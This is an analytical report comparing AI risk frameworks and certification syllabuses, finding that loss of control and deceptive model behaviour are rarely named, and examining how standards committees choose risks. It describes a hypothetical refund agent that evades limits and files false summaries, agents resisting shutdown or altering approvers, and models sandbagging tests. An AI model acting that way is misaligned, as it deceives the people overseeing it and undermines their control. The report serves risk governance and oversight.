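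GARP's programme page does not mention global or existential risks, meaning those that could affect the whole world or threaten humanity's survival. The curriculum may still cover them, because "AI risks and risk factors" is broad enough to include them and the page gives no further detail. GARP publishes learning objectives for each module and reviews the curriculum every year, according to *2026 年 RAI の学習ガイドと学習目標*, the Japanese edition of its study guide. Candidates can check the current year's objectives to see whether existential risk is on the exam.

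If GARP does include it, RAI would be an important exception among these credentials. Financial risk managers already plan for rare and very costly events, such as a banking crisis, so they may find it easier than most to take a severe but uncertain risk seriously.

### Lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001

A lead auditor heads the team that decides whether an organisation meets a standard. PECB, a company that certifies individuals, has an exam for those who audit against ISO/IEC 42001. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* divides its 80 questions as follows:

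| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Principles of AI and AI management systems | 12 |
| Requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 | 8 |
| Audit concepts and principles | 16 |
| Preparing an audit | 9 |
| Conducting an audit | 19 |
| Closing an audit | 7 |
| Managing an audit programme | 9 |

Sixty of the 80 questions are about auditing. The pass mark is 70 per cent, or 56 questions, so a candidate could in principle get every question in the first two subjects wrong and still pass.

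The only types of risk the handbook names are risks to the audit itself. Inherent risk is the chance that something is wrong before any controls apply, control risk is the chance that the organisation's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The handbook covers risks from AI only through the standard, whose annexes candidates must be able to describe.

The sample questions are about an audit of an AI company. Some of its documents have no version numbers or approval dates, and candidates must decide how serious a finding this is. Other questions cover where the audit took place, the order in which the team read the documents and whether it should have reported its conclusions in writing. In the scenario, the auditors observe the use of protective equipment but don't fully assess the company's technology. One question is about that omission, but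 none is about what the company's AI systems do.

*International Training ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Auditor*, a course from the British standards body BSI, has a similar emphasis. Its agenda mostly covers opening meetings, work documents, audit findings and how to audit senior managers.

This is fairly sensible, because an auditor can only fail an organisation for not meeting a requirement, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no requirement to consider deceptive behaviour. Extra exam questions on the subject wouldn't change that. Audit teams can also include technical experts, so the lead auditor doesn't have to understand every system.

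PECB's audit candidates also learn a skill that the other professions could use: how to corroborate evidence, for example by comparing an interview with documents or checking a system directly. An auditor doesn't accept a manager's word that refunds stay within the limit. She would expose the agent's false summaries if she checked them the same way, but she first has to realise that an AI system's account of its own work is a claim that needs corroboration.

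### How each profession would see the refund agent

| Credential | How AI mainly appears | Nearest topic to AI acting against its users' intentions |
|---|---|---|
| AAIA | A process to audit | Whether AI systems follow company policy |
| AAISM | A thing to protect | Human oversight of inputs and outputs |
| AAIR | A source of risk to the enterprise | Oversight at decision points; "emerging AI risk" |
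| SecAI+ | A thing to protect and a security tool | "Excessive agency"; the MIT AI Risk Repository |
| TAISE | A thing to protect and use responsibly | The difference between safety and security |
| RAI | A source of financial loss and damage to reputation | Possibly "AI risks and risk factors" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | A process to audit | None named |

Suppose the clothes shop's accounts department notices that refunds exceed the total in the agent's summaries. A security manager would probably look for a fraudster who had slipped instructions to the agent. A financial risk manager might treat the difference as model error and estimate the yearly loss. An auditor would compare a sample of cases with the bank's records and report that the limit wasn't working.

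All of this is useful, and the auditor would get closest to the facts, but the shop also has to decide what to fix. If it records the problem as fraud, it may start blocking honest customers. If it records the problem as a weak limit, it may lower the limit again, which is what started the problem. Somebody has to consider that the agent is working around the limits to settle complaints, and that it will probably do the same with the next limit.

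## Which risks are missing when the documents are compared?

The clearest gaps are loss of control and deceptive model behaviour. The NIST framework and its profile, ISO/IEC 42001 and the three exam syllabuses compared here do not name either as a risk to look for. Dangerous capabilities are only partly missing, because NIST lists AI help with weapons and cyberattacks as a risk, and CompTIA's security exam covers cyberattacks. All of the documents name discrimination, privacy, attacks on AI systems and unreliable performance. Other published guidance covers the missing risks, but most of it is for companies that develop AI models.

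### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Comparing these documents only with one another would miss any risk that they all leave out, so the comparison needs an outside list. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles one from existing lists. The researchers searched for papers and reports that classify AI risks and kept 43 of the 17,288 records they found. Experts' suggestions had brought the total to 74 documents by December 2025. The researchers sorted most of the 1,725 risks they took from these documents into seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

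They also sorted the risks by cause: whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Under this scheme, a fraudster's cloned voice is intentional harm by a person, a chatbot's invented court case is unintentional harm by an AI system, and a coding agent's false report on its own work would be intentional harm by an AI system. "Intentional" here means that the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the label doesn't depend on whether a model really has intentions.

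Most of the Repository's ten authors work at MIT or the University of Queensland. One is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but the categories reflect 74 documents with very different concerns. The Repository does not measure how likely or severe any risk is, so a missing category shows that two lists differ but does not establish whether practitioners need to know about it.

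### Four marks and one hard case

The comparison covers the NIST framework with its Generative AI Profile, ISO/IEC 42001, the IAPP's AIGP, ISACA's AAIR and CompTIA's SecAI+. The last column uses SecAI+ rather than ISACA's security credential, AAISM, because CompTIA's objectives are much more detailed, so it is easier to check what they leave out.

Each document gets one of four marks for each risk:

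- **Named:** the text presents the risk, or a clear example of it, as something to look for or guard against.
- **General:** some of the wording fits the risk, but a reader could follow it completely without thinking of that risk.
- **Cited:** the text does not cover the risk, but it names a law or document that leads to it.
- **Absent:** none of these applies.

If two marks fit, the one higher in the list applies. Clauses that would cover any risk do not count, because if they did, no risk could be absent from the documents containing them. Examples are ISO's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty", NIST's advice to look for unanticipated risks, and ISACA's task on "emerging AI risk".

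"Misalignment with objectives", one of the AIGP's examples of risk, is hard to classify because it has two possible meanings, and only the meaning researchers use matches a subdomain in the Repository.

The phrase should be marked General. It doesn't qualify as Named, because a candidate could follow the syllabus while studying the phrase only through examples of chatbots that customers don't use. It isn't Absent either, because an exam question about an agent with unwanted aims would fit the wording.

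This decision matters because, if marked Named, the AIGP would be the only one of the five to name that risk. If the IAPP published a definition that matched what researchers mean, the mark should rise to Named. If the definition covered only a poor fit with business plans, the mark should drop to Cited, because the syllabus also covers the EU AI Act, which leads to a code of practice on loss of control.

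### The comparison

The table has nine of the Repository's 24 subdomains: the four that its documents mention most often, attacks on AI systems, and the four closest to loss of control and dangerous capabilities. It also has a row on deceptive behaviour, for which the Repository has no subdomain. Each percentage is the share of the Repository's documents that mention the risk.

| Risk | Repository documents | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIGP | AAIR | SecAI+ |
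|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Unreliable performance | 56% | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Attacks on AI systems | 34% | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| People using AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 60% | Named | General | General | General | Named (cyberattacks) |
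| AI with dangerous capabilities | 26% | Named (in part) | General | General | Absent | Named (in part) |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | General | General | General | General | General |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes | 49% | General | General | General | Absent | Cited |
| Deceptive model behaviour | – | General | Absent | Cited | Absent | Cited |
| Risks from AI agents interacting | 7% | Absent | Absent | Cited | Absent | Cited |

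A practitioner who prepares for any of these exams, or works from either of the other two documents, will come across the risks in the first four rows, which are bias, privacy, security and poor performance. Companies already had these problems before the current wave of AI. A bank, for example, had to treat borrowers fairly, protect their records, keep out hackers and check its forecasts.

The Cited marks are weak evidence that anyone learns about a risk. An AIGP candidate would have to go from the EU AI Act to its code of practice and then read the appendices. SecAI+ lists the MIT AI Risk Repository among its threat-modelling resources, so no risk in the Repository can be absent from the SecAI+ column, but a candidate might look at the Repository once and remember none of the risks in it.

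AAIR has the most Absent marks, although ISACA says the programme focuses on AI-specific risks and leaves out the basics of IT risk. The AAIR outline requires candidates to assess compliance with AI laws, frameworks and standards, but ISACA doesn't name any.

### How far to trust the marks

An outline is much shorter than the material people study, such as ISACA's *AAIR Official Review Manual*. RooCloud's *ISACA AAISM Certification Prep*, a free unofficial study guide, spreads the three domains of ISACA's security exam over 47 lessons, 14 of them on risk and opportunity. A good teacher could easily spend one of those lessons on deceptive behaviour. An Absent mark for a credential therefore means that its published outline gives candidates no reason to expect the topic.

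The certification bodies also keep their live exam questions secret. A question about an agent that resists shutdown could appear under ISACA's task on human oversight, and outsiders wouldn't know. Likewise, a risk marked Named may not appear in any exam question.

The published text of NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 is the whole document, so their Absent marks are more reliable. A general clause can still cover a risk the document doesn't name, but mostly for a team that already knows about that risk.

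Another coder might also mark some cells differently. Slattery and colleagues coded NIST's Generative AI Profile and found 10 of their 24 subdomains in it. They agree with the table on discrimination, privacy and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, and they also found nothing on AI systems pursuing their own goals. But they did not mark the profile as covering attacks on AI systems, although it discusses them. NIST's entry on information security covers both these attacks and the use of AI to help hackers, and perhaps they coded it only as the second. They acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users would sort risks the same way.

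### Dangerous capabilities

The Repository has two subdomains for this subject. One covers people who use AI to carry out cyberattacks, build weapons or cause mass harm. The other covers abilities that make a model dangerous, whether a criminal uses them, the model misuses them or something goes wrong.

NIST clearly names the risk of people misusing AI, but it covers few of the dangerous abilities an AI model might have. The Repository lists eight kinds: deception, weapons development, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, cyberattack, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it. Self-proliferation is the ability to copy itself and obtain the computers and money to keep running. NIST treats only weapons development and cyberattack as risks in their own right.

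This is why NIST's mark is "in part". Slattery and colleagues were stricter and did not find this subdomain in the profile. The abilities that NIST names are the ones a human attacker would want most. Several of those it leaves out, such as situational awareness and self-proliferation, would mainly help a model avoid human control. A security manager who learned about dangerous capabilities from NIST would therefore think of a criminal using a chatbot, and could miss the possibility that the model itself causes harm.

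The wider literature shows the same pattern. Sixty per cent of the Repository's documents mention the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, but only 26 per cent mention dangerous capabilities as a property of the model. NIST's profile is fairly typical in this respect.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the AIGP get General for both subdomains because they cover "misuse" without mentioning cyberattacks or weapons. The only relevant word in ISACA's outline is "attacks", which could include attacks that use AI.

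### Loss of control

Loss of control also falls under two subdomains. In one, people hand over important decisions to AI systems and gradually lose the ability to make them. In the other, a system acts against what its designers or users want, and may resist their attempts to correct it or shut it down.

The table has General in all five columns for the loss of human agency. NIST covers misplaced trust in AI, ISO/IEC 42001 gives guidance on human oversight and lists automation as a risk source, the AIGP mentions autonomy, AAIR includes oversight controls, and SecAI+ lists "excessive agency". A practitioner is therefore very likely to learn that a person should check what an AI system does.

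The documents contain much less about systems that act against people's wishes. NIST's advice on shutting down systems that don't work as expected and ISO/IEC 42001's guidance on logging unusual outputs both apply to this risk, but they also apply to ordinary bugs.

The difference affects the questions people ask. Suppose an insurance company requires a claims handler to approve every payment that an AI agent proposes. Someone who has learned about human oversight will check that the handler actually reviews the payments. Someone who has learned about loss of control will also check whether the agent can change the list of approvers, and will test whether the off switch works when the system resists shutdown.

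In the Repository, 49 per cent of documents mention AI systems that pursue their own goals, but none of the five compared here names this risk. Five documents picked at random from the Repository would all leave it out only about 3 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because many of the Repository's documents are academic papers and some are specifically about advanced AI, but the practitioners' documents still look unusual on this point.

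### Deceptive model behaviour

No column has a Named mark for deceptive behaviour. NIST comes closest because its entry on confabulation includes remarks on deception, but a reader could follow that entry's advice just by checking facts and citations, so NIST's mark is General.

Deception isn't easy to find in the Repository either. Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, but none of the headings contains the word "deception". It appears in two of the descriptions, as something a misaligned system might do and as a dangerous capability. The description of false or misleading information includes the word "deceptive", but only for content that a system produces inadvertently. A team that read only the headings could finish the checklist without considering whether its coding agent reports its work truthfully.

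There is a reasonable case for listing deception under the harms it leads to, since it is usually a means to something else, such as avoiding correction or persuading a person to hand over money. But a false report is often the first thing staff could notice, long before they know what the system was trying to achieve, and a separate heading for deception would give them somewhere to record it.

### How often do other frameworks and laws name these risks?

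Most lists of AI risks are incomplete. The median document in the Repository covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covers 20. The number of risks on a list is also a poor guide to whether it covers the most severe ones. According to the coding by Slattery and colleagues, a 2025 document from IBM covers 16 subdomains, but none of the three on cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities, and AI systems with their own goals. A 2023 document from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology covers only 8, including those three.

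*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also applies the Repository's categories to laws and other governance documents. CSET runs a database of such documents called AGORA. The researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents.

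The findings now use a version of the database from 23 March 2026, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance*. The most and least covered subdomains are in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain*:

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from AI agents interacting |
| Unreliable performance | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
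| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Security, performance and privacy are common here too, so lawmakers and the writers of credentials cover many of the same main risks. Dangerous capabilities and AI systems with their own goals are in neither column, so they fall somewhere in the middle.

These results call for some caution because the method was tested on only six documents before it was used to classify hundreds. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* also says that the language model interpreted "governance failure" too poorly for its high position to be reliable. A law that mentions a risk once may count as covering it, even if it does very little to address that risk.

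The documents neglect interacting agents more consistently. Only 7 per cent of the Repository's documents mention this risk, the governance documents rarely do, and no column in the comparison above has more than a Cited for it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list for people who audit AI systems, points to a similar gap for AI agents in general. It has a separate category for agents, covering the actions they take with software tools and the ways they can fail when they work together. It reports thin matches between that category and existing frameworks, with good matches only in ones from 2025 and 2026, such as a list of security risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security.

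### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a detailed public document on all three missing risks. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can choose to follow it to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months.

Developers who sign the code must always assess four risks, listed in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text:

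- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example on power or water systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

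According to CSET's summary of the code, a developer that finds a risk too high must add safeguards and reassess the model until the risk is acceptable.

Deception appears throughout the code as a possible cause of the four risks, but is not one of them. The European Commission defines it as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". This includes a model that detects a test and deliberately does badly, and developers must use testing methods that reduce the chance of this. The definition is broader than researchers' usual understanding of deceptive model behaviour because it doesn't mention intent, so it might also include a model that unintentionally repeats the same error to everyone.

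The code's wording is often clearer than that of the practitioners' documents. It lists "misalignment with human intent" among the tendencies that could make a model dangerous, and readers are unlikely to mistake that phrase for a poor fit with a company's business plan. It also includes AI models among possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. This helps explain the risk to security staff, who already know how to deal with insiders by limiting what each one can access and keeping records that insiders can't alter.

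The EU code's approach to uncertain risks also differs from NIST's rule against speculative ones. Developers who sign the code accept a precautionary principle for risks that the scientific data can't yet fully settle, and agree to consider where AI research seems to be heading.

The code has few intended readers. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the statement in the Future of Life Institute copy. They warned that the law's threshold for computing power might cover hundreds of models within a few years. A hospital or an insurer that only buys access to a model might still encounter the code, because developers agree to make it easier for customers and users to report serious incidents.

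### Berkeley's versions of the NIST framework

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have shown that the missing risks fit into NIST's framework. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) keeps NIST's four functions and numbered subcategories and adds guidance for developers of large models.

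Under MAP 5.1, where NIST tells organisations to estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, they list six things that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm:

- bias and discrimination that many systems share
- damage to public trust or democracy
- failures that strike many systems together
- misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction
- the ability to manipulate or deceive people in harmful ways
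- loss of understanding and control of a system in the real world

The list gives examples of catastrophic risks, which are missing from NIST's advice to stop when such risks are present. Barrett and colleagues quote that advice and use it to recommend that developers decide in advance which risks they will not accept. A company that already follows the NIST framework could add the six items to its work under MAP 5.1 without changing anything else.

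The profile is mainly for developers of the largest models. According to the profile, it can also help companies that build products on those models, as well as evaluators and regulators. A deployer could use the profile to judge whether its supplier follows good practice, but would have to skip a lot of advice on training models.

A newer Berkeley profile on AI agents, published in February 2026, is more relevant to deployers. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), an article on a marketing news site, describes its contents. Several of the profile's risk categories share names with the Repository's domains, such as "privacy and security" and "malicious actors and misuse". But the profile has a separate category for loss of control, which includes agents that undermine a shutdown, copy themselves or act faster than anyone can monitor.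 It also covers agents that misrepresent their abilities or intentions to pass a test.

The agent profile includes tasks for companies that buy agents as well as for those that build them. Buyers should assess the risks, put safeguards for agents into their contracts and require suppliers to disclose each agent's level of autonomy, from L0 (direct human control) to L5 (the user only observes). At the two highest levels, an organisation needs an emergency shutdown, full activity logs and managed permissions. It should also take steps to prevent an agent from getting around a shutdown.

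These instructions would have helped the clothes shop with the refund agent. Its buyer would have known to ask about the agent's autonomy before signing, and its staff would have had a reason to test the off switch against an agent that kept working. The automatic shutdown might not have caught the split refunds, though. PPC Land reports that the shutdown should respond to events such as an agent reaching systems outside its authority, and the refund agent was using permissions the shop had given it.

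The agent profile acknowledges that following it also takes more money and expertise than managing other general-purpose AI. A small shop would probably have to choose a few measures, such as narrow permissions and independent payment records.

### The BlueDot Impact courses

BlueDot Impact, a London-based non-profit, has run free courses on AI safety and governance since 2022. It is the closest thing here to an alternative to the credentials because it also teaches working professionals, from technical staff at AI companies to government policymakers. BlueDot reports over 5,000 students in total on one page and over 10,000 on another, and the lower figure may be older.

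The outline of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course lists five units. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that could match people at most mental tasks. The unit on harm has separate parts on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. Students also examine objections to the arguments and plan their own work.

Deception is part of a more advanced course, *Technical AI Safety*, and BlueDot Impact strongly recommends taking the strategy course first. A participant's page about the six-week 2025 course of the same name lists "Deception and Scheming" as a main subject, along with safer training methods and model testing. A compliance officer who took only the strategy course could therefore learn a good deal about loss of control but much less about how a model might mislead her.

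The strategy course also has gaps. None of its unit or lesson titles mentions discrimination, privacy or attacks on AI systems, three of the four risks that every document in the comparison names. Someone who had taken only this course might think to ask whether an agent could resist being switched off, but would still need to learn elsewhere what the law requires when a company uses AI to choose between job applicants.

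## Who decides which risks get onto the lists?

Fairly small groups of volunteers, company employees and officials decide which risks get onto the lists. Exam boards ask experts what practitioners need to know, an ISO committee looks for wording that national delegations can accept, and NIST staff write drafts and invite public comments. Industry has a large share of the seats on the committees for which figures exist. No single cause explains why loss of control and deceptive model behaviour are missing from the lists. The documents' age is the simplest explanation, but one of the weakest.

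### How an exam board writes a syllabus

Most professional exams start with a job analysis. The board asks a panel of experienced practitioners to list the tasks in a job, then surveys a larger group on how often they do each task and how much it matters. The answers help set the exam blueprint. ISACA has long used job analysis for its information systems auditor exam. Writers draft questions on each task, and reviewers throw out any that are ambiguous or have two defensible answers. Boards often try new questions on real candidates without scoring them, which is probably why 15 of the AIGP's 100 questions don't count.

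An accurate survey can still miss a new risk. Suppose a compliance officer has never compared an AI agent's reports with its logs, because nobody taught her that the reports might be false. The panel may not list this task in the survey, and if it does, she will answer that she never does it. The next syllabus will then leave the task out, and the next group of candidates won't learn it either.

The IAPP had a more basic difficulty in 2023, because there were few people working in AI governance whom it could ask about their jobs. Its account of writing the first AIGP syllabus describes experts, volunteers and drafts, but doesn't mention a survey. So many members and outsiders offered to help that the association finished much faster than usual. Its certification team consulted people in privacy, law, ethics, academia and computer science. IBM staff commented on drafts, and IBM's chief privacy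 officer sat on the IAPP's AI advisory board.

Brenda Leong, a lawyer who was executive editor of the AIGP curriculum, said that privacy and data protection have enough in common with AI risks to be "a really sufficient place to start". This is reasonable, because privacy staff already know how to assess impacts, negotiate with vendors and handle incidents, which are all useful skills for AI. But experience with customer databases gives them little reason to doubt an AI agent's reports.

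The privacy profession included some safety material in its first syllabus. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher on the IAPP's advisory board, said that the syllabus covered "evolving safety research", but did not specify which research. The IAPP later turned to practical duties and cut its domain on open debates. People at the IAPP therefore knew about the field, so ignorance is not a good explanation for its small place in the current exam.

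### How ISO writes a standard

ISO/IEC 42001 came from SC 42, the subcommittee on AI of a joint ISO and IEC technical committee called JTC 1. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the UK. Each has a "mirror committee" of local experts who agree on the national position. A standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A national body or another participant proposes the standard, and the members vote on whether to start work.
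2. A working group of experts writes a draft. A convenor runs the meetings and an editor looks after the text.
3. National bodies comment, and the group revises the draft until it has consensus.
4. National bodies vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A second vote on a final draft may follow.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

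Consensus means that no important party still firmly opposes a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees. This favors general wording, because nobody has much reason to object to "level of automation" as a source of risk. If a delegate proposed "an agent may evade its operator's limits", others could argue about whether this is realistic and whose products it describes. That may be part of why the risk sources in ISO/IEC 42001 are so broad, but outsiders can't check because SC 42's discussions are not public.

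Europe has a similar committee, JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. JTC 21 is writing "harmonised standards" for the EU AI Act. Once the European Commission has approved such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Drafts go through a public enquiry before national bodies vote. Anyone in a member country can comment during the enquiry, even without belonging to a standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

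### Who sits on the committees?

The most detailed count of JTC 21's members comes from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers identified 143 people on the committee, mostly through LinkedIn. They also examined the few national committees that publish their membership:

| Committee | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
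|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| French mirror committee | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| UK mirror committee (89 people) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Dutch mirror committee (52 people) | 58% | Not given | Not given |
| ISO standards in general (2004 study) | About half, including consultants | Under 10% | 3% |

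There are no comparable public figures for SC 42, and a study from 2004 is poor evidence about an AI committee today. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a vice president in Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led working groups. Its sources, giving an impression rather than a count, said the international work was done almost exclusively by big technology companies.

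The European Commission has given two rather different accounts of JTC 21's membership. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical work and said the full list had more than 200 experts. In February 2026 the Commission told the EU's ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire JTC 21 launched in March 2025.

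These claims may be easier to reconcile than they look. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 people from corporations and 24 from consultancies. If the consultants had described themselves as independent, only 38 per cent of its sample would have been corporate. Both methods also have weaknesses. People with something to sell may be more likely to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, and the Commission did not report how many experts answered the questionnaire. Neither count suggests that civil society has close to half the seats.

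Headcounts also don't capture many sources of influence. Experts in the working groups speak for themselves or their employers, but national delegations cast the votes. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on a national committee estimated that about twenty people keep up with the work and no more than five write the text. These accounts are anonymous, but they are consistent with the advantage an organisation gains from having staff who can attend every meeting.

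Organisations other than large companies also hold some of the leading positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the European standards on AI risk management and quality management. ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for work on standards of all kinds. These organisations can argue over a draft but cannot vote on it.

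Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the administration of EU institutions. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was still asking about public access to JTC 21's minutes and membership, according to her letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). For now, a compliance officer who wonders why a draft omits a risk can't look up who argued for leaving it out.

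### The European dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

One disagreement that became public was over whether Europe should use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard under the AI Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, and US technology companies pushed for Europe to use it. The dispute delayed work on the European standard by more than a year.

The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. Officials objected that ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. This objection is a little harsh, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment, although the organisation still decides how much risk to accept. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit.

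A strong outside reviewer can therefore reject a standard that industry wants. Such a reviewer wouldn't necessarily close the gaps examined here, because the argument was about people's rights, not about agents that evade control. A better definition of risk helps close those gaps only if somebody applies it to such agents.

### How NIST writes a framework

NIST is much more open. For the main framework, it asked the public for information, published several drafts for comment and held workshops. NIST says it also keeps the comments on its website. For the Generative AI Profile, it consulted a public working group that focused on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (where a piece of content came from). The group could discuss deceptive behaviour under these subjects, but none of them would lead it to do so.

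Outsiders can comment on a NIST draft but can't vote on it. NIST staff decide what to change without having to win over national delegations, which makes the process faster than ISO's. NIST approved the final profile less than eight weeks after comments closed. But commenters may never learn why NIST didn't adopt a suggestion, such as MIRI's request for a category on misalignment.

NIST still works this way. In spring 2026 it held virtual working sessions on its profile for cybersecurity and AI, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*. In November it asked for comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft is relevant to dangerous capabilities because "uplift" usually means the extra ability a person gains from using AI, for example to carry out a cyberattack.

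Other parts of the US government are less open. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without releasing it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Practitioners therefore can't use it to learn which risks to look for.

### What the White House told NIST to remove

NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, so its political superiors can override its drafting process. In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* directed the department to revise the framework through NIST and "eliminate references" to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction is formally a "recommended policy action", but an agency has little room to refuse its own government. It appears in a part of the plan about free speech and American values, so the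 stated reason was political rather than a finding that these risks had less evidence behind them.

The instruction on misinformation has an odd target, because the main framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, as CSET pointed out. The Generative AI Profile does, under information integrity, one of its twelve risks. That risk could lose most of its content if NIST also applied the instruction to the profile.

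Removing references to diversity could also affect how organisations look for unfamiliar risks. The framework recommends involving people with varied backgrounds and expertise in decisions about risk, partly because they are more likely to notice emerging problems. NIST could keep that advice in other words, for instance by asking for a mix of professions.

Companies can keep managing any risk that NIST deletes, but the law firm Arnold & Porter advised deployers that they may have to supplement the framework to do so (Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025)). A company with its own lawyers can do that easily enough, but a small firm that downloads the new version may not notice that anything was removed.

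NIST's project page gives no date or list of changes for the revised framework. The same Action Plan also led NIST towards a subject closer to loss of control by prompting a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST says the resulting report covers harm from AI systems' "unintended actions". Political authority can therefore add risks to the agenda as well as remove them.

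### How to tell the explanations apart

People give many reasons for the gaps, and most of them sound plausible. They are easier to judge by asking what each would lead one to expect:

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Drafters demand evidence | The same drafters add the risk for the same readers once new findings appear |
| Readers are mostly deployers | One organisation names the risk for developers but omits it for deployers in the same year |
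| Exams need settled answers | Exams omit the risk, but frameworks without an exam name it |
| Surveys describe present jobs | Syllabuses based on surveys omit the risk, but syllabuses from expert panels name it |
| Revision is slow | New documents name the risk and old ones don't |
| Lists follow existing law | The risk appears soon after a law requires companies to manage it |
| Companies protect their interests | Records show companies asking drafters to delete or weaken the risk |
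| Few safety researchers take part | Similar documents name the risk when safety researchers help to write them |

Several of these can be true at once, and the answer may differ between an exam and a standard.

### Evidence and the age of the documents

NIST said it excluded "speculative" risks because they lacked evidence. But between the draft and the final profile, it dropped deceptive behaviour and widened the entry on weapons. The research can hardly have changed enough in those three months to justify both decisions. Perhaps NIST accepted weaker evidence for weapons because the harm could be so severe. That would be sensible, but the same reasoning would apply to loss of control.

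Later events fit NIST's explanation better. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling control incidents and similar failures, so NIST was willing to name the risk by then. But the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and either new evidence or a new audience could explain the change.

Slow revision only partly explains these gaps. AAIR, which ISACA launched in April 2026, has the most Absent marks of the five sources compared above. The IAPP reviews its syllabus every year, but the syllabus still does not clearly name loss of control or deceptive behaviour. A UK government document from 2023 already covered AI systems that pursue their own goals. Age better explains the gap in ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from 2023 and could stay unchanged until 2028, but its drafters could have included that risk at the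 time.

### Readers, exams and the law

What deployers can control doesn't explain the lists very well, though most practitioners work at deployers and a hospital could fairly ask why it should study a problem that only its supplier can fix. NIST's profile already includes a good deal of advice that only developers can follow, and the AIGP has as many questions on developing AI as on deploying it. Drafters also included an entry on weapons, which is among the risks a hospital can least control.

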